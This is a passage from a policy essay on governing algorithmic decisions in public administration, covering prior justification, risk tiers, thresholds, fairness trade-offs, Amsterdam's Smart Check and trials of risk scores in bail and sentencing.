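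Two other penalty powers resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. Five advocacy organisations objected that the department had not answered their questions. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, said more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in one year before the pause.

In 2018 the software's answer to the second step was right because the statute read "must". It became wrong when the amendment took effect, although the code had not changed. An agency that automates a decision should therefore record the exact words of the law it relied on and assign someone to repeat the second step whenever those words change.

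### Making the agency prove its case first

An agency that goes through the five steps in private may reach whatever conclusions suit it. Green proposes that a public body should have to justify an algorithm in writing and then win public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The written justification has two parts. In the first, the agency shows that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It checks for "red lines", meaning uses that no gain in accuracy could make acceptable (Green would include police facial recognition). It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the task itself, the outcome it predicts can be measured properly, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. Decisions with higher stakes require stronger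 evidence of this.

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

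The second part of the justification is evidence that people can oversee the algorithm well. Green presumes they can't until the agency shows otherwise, because most of the studies he reviewed found that people oversee algorithms poorly. He wants developers to test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and wants the agency to plan how it will monitor overrides after launch. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required such a test before deployment.

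The agency then publishes the justification, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Approval comes after a published report and a public meeting. National agencies could adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

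All this costs money, and a small town can't easily run laboratory studies on its caseworkers. Towns could share the results, but only up to a point, since Green himself notes that practitioners respond to algorithms differently depending on local arrangements. Delay is a cost too. Suppose a city wrongly refuses 1,000 entitled tenants a year. A new system would cut that to 600 if it works. If it doesn't, wrong refusals rise to 1,800, and the city needs two years to notice. A six-month review of a good system causes 200 wrong refusals that the city could have avoided, while stopping a bad one prevents 1,600. If *p* is the probability that the system is good, and the review catches every bad system, the review reduces the expected number of wrong refusals when

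1,600 × (1 − *p*) > 200 × *p*,

which means whenever *p* is below about 89 per cent. If the review catches only half of the bad systems, the figure falls to 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but two years is not a pessimistic guess, since the Australian cancellations ran for almost 27 months. For a low-stakes system, or one with a long record in similar cities, a quicker review would make sense.

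A more serious weakness is that Green requires much more evidence about the algorithm than about the process it would replace. He does say that agencies can reject an algorithm without keeping the status quo, and that they should consider other reforms. But if a council votes a system down and changes nothing else, tenants still face whatever errors and prejudices the caseworkers already had, which nobody has had to justify in writing. The written justification should therefore also assess the current process, using the same files and the same standard. Public approval can also go wrong, as it did with Flint's water pipes.

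The Australian case also shows that democratic review alone is not enough. Advocacy groups warned about automation during the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 amendments. Parliament responded by ordering DEWR's head to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards covering natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. But it set no deadline, and more than four years later, in September 2026, DEWR held a public consultation on a draft. A council that approves a system could avoid this by making its permission conditional on the safeguards being in place and having it lapse when the underlying law changes.

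### Sorting systems by risk

Most governments sort AI systems into classes and attach duties to each class, rather than putting each system to a vote. In Canada, the class depends on how serious a decision's effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. The levels below come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

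| Level | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

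Departments determine a system's impact level through an algorithmic impact assessment, which they must publish before the system goes live. The duties also cover decision support, so a department can't avoid them by having an officer sign off on each result. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after its fourth review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. A department planning a system in December 2026 must follow the amended text.

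The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by use. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, along with many used in policing, migration and the courts. A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most systems on the list. The assessment describes who will be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency has to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

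In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that did not, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. It does not cover state and local bodies, which run most American child-protection and bail systems.

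These schemes might not have stopped the Australian cancellations. The European Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it probably would not cover a system like Australia's. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such software "hand-coded" and shows that it still needs scrutiny, because a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may look neutral and still discriminate against women on maternity leave. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* does include rule-based systems, but the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, limits this to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which would have excluded one from 2018.

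Even for a newer system, an assessor might have judged the loss of four weeks' money to be short-term and reversible. That would have put the decision at Level II, which requires no human involvement, even though the Australian statute required an official to exercise discretion. The Canadian rule that would have helped most requires departments, whatever the system's level, to check on a schedule that its outcomes comply with the programme's own legislation.

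Risk classes help an agency decide how much testing a system needs and who must sign off on it, but they are a poor guide to whether the system may make decisions at all. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that one tier can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, which differ in how far anyone can explain them and in who is accountable for their mistakes. An agency should settle whether the law allows a system to make the decision before it looks up the system's risk level.

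### A heating allowance and a call about a child

Suppose Marta's city pays €300 each October to every resident aged 67 or over. Under the by-law, the city "shall pay" it, so officials have no discretion. The civil register holds almost everyone's date of birth, and the city can correct a missed payment within days. At present residents have to apply, and some who are entitled never do. A simple database query would find most of them, so the city has no reason to buy a model that learns from data.

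The payment is therefore a good candidate for full automation, and having an official review each case would only slow it down. The exceptions are people whose entries in the register may be wrong or incomplete, such as a refugee whose birth date a clerk guessed, or a man with no fixed address. The system can pay everyone who clearly qualifies, but it should not send refusals. Anyone it leaves out should be able to bring documents to an official who can order the payment.

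The second decision starts when a teacher phones a child-protection hotline about a bruise. A call screener has to decide whether to send a social worker to the home. The statute requires a visit where there is "reasonable cause to suspect" harm, and the screener must judge whether the call meets that standard. The outcome is also hard to measure. The county knows whether anyone reported the family again, but neighbours and teachers report some families more readily than others. If a court moves the child into care, nobody learns what would have happened at home. Mistakes in either direction may be impossible to undo, because an injured child may not recover and a family can't forget an investigation.

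Under Green's scheme, a person should make this decision, and the county may add an algorithm only if research shows that screeners decide better with it. But the current process may be poor too. A screener with a few minutes and four separate databases can easily miss three earlier reports about the same child. The county should first try a search tool that puts all the earlier reports on one page, without a risk score. If it still wants a score, it should compare screeners who have the page and the score with screeners who have only the page. If it instead compared them with screeners using the four databases, it would attribute to the score any benefits that came from having the reports on one page.

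Even if the score passed that trial, the council could still reject it. A model has more records on families who have relied on public services than on families who have paid for private help. Residents may think it wrong to watch poor parents more closely for that reason, however well the score predicts. A trial can't settle that objection, so the council should hear from families who have relied on public services before it votes.

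## Setting the system's goals and thresholds by public values

Before a council votes on a child-protection score, somebody has decided what the score predicts, which records it uses, how much each kind of mistake matters and what happens to families who score above the threshold. The council can learn almost nothing about these choices from an accuracy figure, although each of them puts some people's interests ahead of others'.

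### Where values enter a score

No database records whether a child is in danger, so designers have to predict a proxy, a recorded event that tends to accompany danger. The tool in *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in American child protection, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years of the call. Removal usually implies serious danger, but like repeat reports, it is a flawed proxy because the authorities may remove some children more readily than others. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model's test results can depend heavily on the proxy its developers choose.

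The choice of data involves values too. The Family Screening Tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses linked records from 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health services, addiction services and the county jail. Its use of disability information led to legal scrutiny. The tool's creators could defend this use by saying that it makes the forecast more accurate, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that critics regard that defence as a value judgement that others may reject.

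Designers then decide how much weight to give each result. In the county studied in *Better Together*, the screen listed a score for every child in the household and displayed the highest most prominently. A family with one child at high risk and three at low risk therefore looked like a high-risk family. This design makes sense if missing an endangered child is by far the worst mistake, but less sense if a needless investigation also harms the other three children.

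Finally, the right threshold depends on the action it triggers. Allegheny County also has a model called Hello Baby, which helps it decide which families to offer early support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares this model with the county's screening tool. A false positive from the screening tool may contribute to separating a family unjustly, whereas one from Hello Baby may only lead the county to offer help to parents who don't need it. The county can reasonably accept many more false positives from Hello Baby.

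*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the Allegheny developers' design decisions acted as policy choices outside democratic oversight. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they have to choose a proxy and a threshold to build the system.

### The price of catching one more fraud

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. A model scores every claim. With a loose threshold, it catches 80 per cent of the fraud and flags 10 per cent of the honest claims. With a strict one, it catches 50 per cent of the fraud and flags 2 per cent of the honest claims.

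| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 | 100 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 980 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 34% |

The loose threshold finds 60 more frauds and wrongly flags 784 more people, or about 13 for each additional fraud.

Accuracy doesn't help decide whether that trade-off is right. The strict threshold classifies 97 per cent of claims correctly and the loose one about 90 per cent, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent correctly. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about predicting reoffending and call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

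The office could try to choose between the thresholds by comparing their financial costs and savings. If each fraud costs €2,000 and each investigation €100, catching 60 more frauds saves €120,000, and the 844 additional investigations cost €84,400. The loose threshold therefore saves a net €35,600, or about €45 for each of the 784 additional people it wrongly flags. It is worthwhile only if a needless investigation does the average honest claimant less than about €45 of harm.

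Data can show how long investigations delay payments and how many tenants fall behind with the rent meanwhile, but not how much public money a city should give up to spare an honest person a home visit. If the office asked claimants what they would pay to avoid a visit, they would name small sums because they have little money, and the city would then be treating their poverty as a reason to investigate them.

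Once somebody has set the price, the threshold follows from it. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *m* the harm of missing a fraud and *f* the harm of flagging an honest claim. Flagging does less expected harm than leaving the claim alone when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, which means when *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) applies this rule to flood warnings in a fictitious town. People consulted there judge missing an extreme flood to be about four times as bad as a false alarm, so the town should warn once the probability of one reaches 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. A benefits office that considers a missed fraud 13 times as bad as a wrongful flag should investigate once the probability of fraud reaches about 7 per cent. Many programmers use 50 per cent, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare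 Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes that figure as a convention with no clear principle behind it.

Staffing can override stated priorities. An office with enough investigators for 300 cases a year can handle the 296 flags from the strict threshold but not the 1,140 from the loose one. In the model in *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), stated priorities determine the threshold only while there is spare capacity. Once there is none, the capacity limit determines it. A council that votes on the investigators' budget may therefore be deciding how much weight to give a wrongful flag without discussing it.

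### Calibration and equal error rates

The totals also don't show who gets flagged. American courts use a commercial risk score called COMPAS. Julia Angwin and colleagues criticised it because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that a given score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that a score generally can't be fair in both senses.

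Defenders of COMPAS relied on its calibration within each group, while critics wanted equal error rates across groups. In a benefits office, equal error rates would mean that people with correct claims run the same risk of being wrongly flagged whatever their group, and that the system misses the same share of each group's faulty claims.

In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, have 1,000 claims each. The base rate, or share of claims that are faulty, is 40 per cent in North and 20 per cent in South. The model scores every claim at either 60 or 10 per cent, and the office investigates those scored at 60.

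| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 60% | 600 (360 faulty, 240 correct) | 200 (120 faulty, 80 correct) |
| Claims scored 10% | 400 (40 faulty, 360 correct) | 800 (80 faulty, 720 correct) |
| Correct claims flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Faulty claims missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both districts, yet a person with a correct claim is four times as likely to be investigated in North. In each district, 40 per cent of flagged claims are correct, but the model flags three times as many claims in North, where fewer claims are correct overall.

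The office could cut North's rate of wrongful flags to 10 per cent by investigating only a quarter of its high scores. It would then miss 310 of North's 400 faulty claims, and two people with the same score would get different treatment because of where they live.

An identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, and that Darapaneni and colleagues discuss, shows why no cleverer threshold solves the problem. Write FPR for the false-positive rate, FNR for the false-negative rate, *b* for the base rate and PPV for the share of flags that are right. Then

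FPR = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

For North this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, which is 40 per cent. If PPV is the same in two groups and *b* differs, FPR or FNR must also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores in general: calibration and balanced errors are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This result holds for human decision-makers as well as software, so a city can't avoid the conflict by going back to caseworkers.

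The theorem takes the base rates as given, but a city should question them. North may have more recorded errors only because investigators have spent more time there.

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest choosing between the measures according to the action that follows. Equal false-negative rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A welfare investigation is harder to place, because it is formally a second look but may involve an official entering the claimant's bedroom. A city should publish several measures even if it prefers one, because reporting only one can hide the trade-off, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out.

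### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to make these choices carefully. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would select welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can demand bank records and in some cases visit homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found wrongdoing. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

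Smart Check supported officials' decisions on applications. Its designers picked a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one official checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third decided on the application.

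The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model's code, along with aggregate results that the city supplied. It found problems in the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, although caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population.

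To test the model's fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
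| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures and better on the fourth. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47 per cent of Dutch cases. Nobody can tell from the labels whether non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes or officials were more suspicious of them.

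The city then ran the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems in their files and more to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, which the city had not checked, and that gap grew too.

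In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on live applications. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed and that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

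Accounts of the system's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but the chance of one finding something barely changed. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the system performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot. If so, the city had no caseworkers' results from the same months for comparison, and its claim of better performance is hard to check. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, which would be unsurprising for a model trained mostly on positive cases.

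The pilot was also small. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 per cent gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city could not have ruled out discrimination by its caseworkers either. Stopping was still defensible, since the model had shown no clear benefit. But the city went back to a manual process in which it had itself measured bias, and repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. By its own rough estimate,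 it had spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

### Whose values count

Officials chose Smart Check's purpose and its fairness measure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes public officials as agents who exercise delegated authority on the public's behalf, within mandates set by law. Legislators can decide who is entitled to welfare and forbid the use of nationality, but they can hardly write a threshold of 0.56 into a statute, because the right number changes whenever somebody retrains the model. An instruction to "combat fraud" also leaves open how many honest people officials may investigate to find one more person committing fraud.

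An elected council can answer that question, if officials ask it. Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, concluded that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as "What do we think is justified?" An elected council's weakness here is that most voters will never apply for welfare, so they share in the savings without risking a home visit.

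The city could choose a citizens' panel by lot and give it several days to study the evidence, perhaps with AI tools that help groups deliberate. The panel would show what ordinary residents think of the 13-to-1 trade-off once they understand it. But because its members aren't elected, it can only advise the council and can't bind other residents.

Surveys reach more people but give a city less information. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* describes how, in May 2023, the city asked residents online whether and how they wanted to take part in decisions about its algorithms. Such answers can help a city plan a consultation, but they depend too much on the wording of the questions to be used to set a threshold. For example, many people who want the city to fight fraud would hesitate if the question mentioned 13 honest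 claimants.

The people a system will affect know things its designers don't. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first discussed Smart Check in late 2021. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, because it considered the use of age discriminatory and thought that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. The council could influence the system's design but not its purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied.

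Benefit recipients, like taxpayers, have an interest in the outcome, so they have a strong claim to be heard and given a reasoned answer, but not to a veto. Applicants could keep their data out of Smart Check, and Çapkurt notes that none did, but this is weak evidence that they approved, because somebody who needs money for food may fear that refusing would look suspicious. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for finding out people's views on fairness, to be used alongside community engagement and impact evaluation.

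All this supports the common objection that the phrase "human values" hides conflicts between people. A taxpayer who hates fraud and a claimant who dreads a home visit both have human values, so an agency that claims its system follows human values has favoured some people's values over others' without admitting it.

The objection is right about the phrase, but it doesn't show that the conflict can't be settled. People who disagree about tax rates still mostly pay their taxes, because they could argue and vote beforehand and can try to change the law afterwards. Fair procedures can settle a threshold in the same way. But people also disagree about which procedures are fair, and a minority that loses every vote has little reason to respect the result. Some outcomes, such as counting a person's nationality against her, therefore have to be ruled out whatever the majority wants. Decisions also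 need an expiry date, so that the losing side gets another chance to change them.

In Marta's city, the result could be a short resolution with four conditions. The fraud model may wrongly flag at most three honest claimants for each fraud it finds. A flag leads to a letter asking for documents and never stops a payment. The office publishes error rates for each group and suspends the model if they differ by more than a stated margin that allows for chance differences. The permission lapses after two years. The strict threshold in the fraud example meets the first condition, with about two wrongful flags per fraud found, and the loose one fails it, with about six. A councillor who thinks three is too many can propose a limit of one, and the data scientists would then have to find a stricter threshold or report that the model can't meet that limit.

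## What officials do with AI advice: the experimental and field evidence

After a council has chosen a threshold, a caseworker still has to decide whether to follow a flag, ignore it or treat it as one clue among several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the official, and whether the official decides better with it than without it.

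Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next. If a model finds 70 of every 100 tenants about to fall into arrears, that is useful, but a caseworker who knows the estate may find 80. If the model finds 90 and she distrusts it, she will still find only 80. A model that finds only 60 could still help her if those 60 include tenants she would have missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, in which only the last phase measures what the drug does for patients at scale.

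Most of the careful evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges receive risk scores before they rule on bail or pass sentence.

### Predicting trouble before trial

Researchers often measure a tool's predictive power by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a defendant who later missed court or committed a new offence than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. The tools therefore predict better than chance, but not strongly. Where they predict rearrest, some of that power may reflect where the police make arrests.

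Comparing a tool with judges is harder because of the "selective labels" problem. Researchers can see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In their data, cases went to judges at random, and some judges released more people than others. The behaviour of people whom lenient judges released therefore provides evidence about similar people whom strict judges jailed.

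In simulations, a machine-learning model that chose whom to release cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

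This became a leading argument for algorithms in bail decisions, but no judge in the simulations received any advice, so the study addresses the second question but not the third. Its answer to the second also depends on assumptions about what judges want. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. An algorithm did better in the cases where they made those mistakes. Whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs jailing people against preventing crime.

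### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points scale that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

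*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The two teams published counts that give these percentages:

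| | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Released on a promise, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released on a promise, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about 75 per cent of cases when the judge could see its advice, and in 70 per cent when the judge could not. Seeing the advice therefore produced a net increase in agreement of only about one case in 18, so the 75 per cent figure overstates how often the judge followed the tool. The advice moved some decisions towards bail and others towards release, which is why the overall share of cash bail hardly changed.

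The trial also gets around the selective labels problem. Judges can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But because the printouts were assigned at random, the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble should be the same in both groups, so each additional one released means one fewer who faced needless bail. On the figures in the table, mistakes of the first kind were 1.1 percentage points lower with the advice and those of the second kind 0.7 points lower, a total reduction of about 1.7 points. The margin of error on that simple calculation is about seven points either way, so the improvement is not statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined method, also found no significant improvement.

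An interim result with that margin does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. However, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers the whole period and also found no change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Decisions did move towards the advice. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, release on a promise fell from 58 to 45 per cent. But 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group.

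Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect forecast would have prevented little crime. Before buying any tool, an agency could ask what would change if its officials always chose correctly.

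The PSA alone would also have done worse than the judge, because it recommended cash bail for many people who did not need it. In the 2025 version of their article, Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weight given to needless bail from a hundredth to a hundred times the weight given to a missed new crime. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight in that range, and the judge was clearly better when needless bail counted about 1.8 or more times as much as a missed new crime. They also had Llama 3, an open language model, make the decisions, and it did worse than the judge. That model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to what a language model could do now.

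### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of non-violent felonies, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

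Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compares people who scored just below a cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups are much alike, so a difference in their sentences must come mostly from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for diversion, and they seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

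Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less blameworthy, and they continued to do so. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges were free to depart from the advice, and the actual rise was 4 percentage points.

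Those acts of leniency look like mistakes if reoffending is the only measure, but a sentence also expresses blame, which the score did not measure. Virginia's legislature could have settled the conflict by saying whether a defendant's youth should count for or against them.

Other departures from the advice are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. In the courts that responded most to the tool, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew. An override rate does not distinguish these decisions from leniency towards young defendants.

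In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges to try to separate good overrides of an algorithm from bad ones. In the 2023 working-paper version, about nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, both groups seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked, but different ones. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. With so few judges this is suggestive at most, but it fits Aristotle's view that practical wisdom lies in seeing which particulars matter.

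### When a person and a machine do better together

Outside the courts, researchers have run enough experiments to average the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations so that studies using different scales can be averaged.

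People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison is the relevant one for a public body when the law requires a human decision, and it is encouraging. If the law allows automation, the second comparison suggests that adding a person may make decisions worse.

The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person lost some of its advantage (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks:

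| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who can barely do the task have no basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's. If this hypothesis is right, more official tasks will come to resemble the fake-review task as systems improve, and a human check will more often lower accuracy.

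The experiments differed widely, and many used online volunteers or students, who lacked a caseworker's training and responsibility. Accuracy also doesn't capture whatever a person adds by being accountable for a decision. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

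The review also offers tentative evidence about language models. When the task was to produce something, such as a text or an image, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone. That small gain could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks probably isn't. So a model that helps a caseworker write a clear letter may be more useful than one that tells her what to decide. In practice, the two are hard to separate because a draft refusal letter already contains a decision. The review's experiments also predate today's models, and a result for photographs of birds is a weak basis for predicting how an official will handle a fluent, well-argued draft that is wrong.

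### Deference in the laboratory, overrides in court

Lawyers and psychologists often warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Green distinguishes omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from commission errors, where someone follows advice that the evidence contradicts. But judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert people, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the court studies that judges relied too heavily on the tools.

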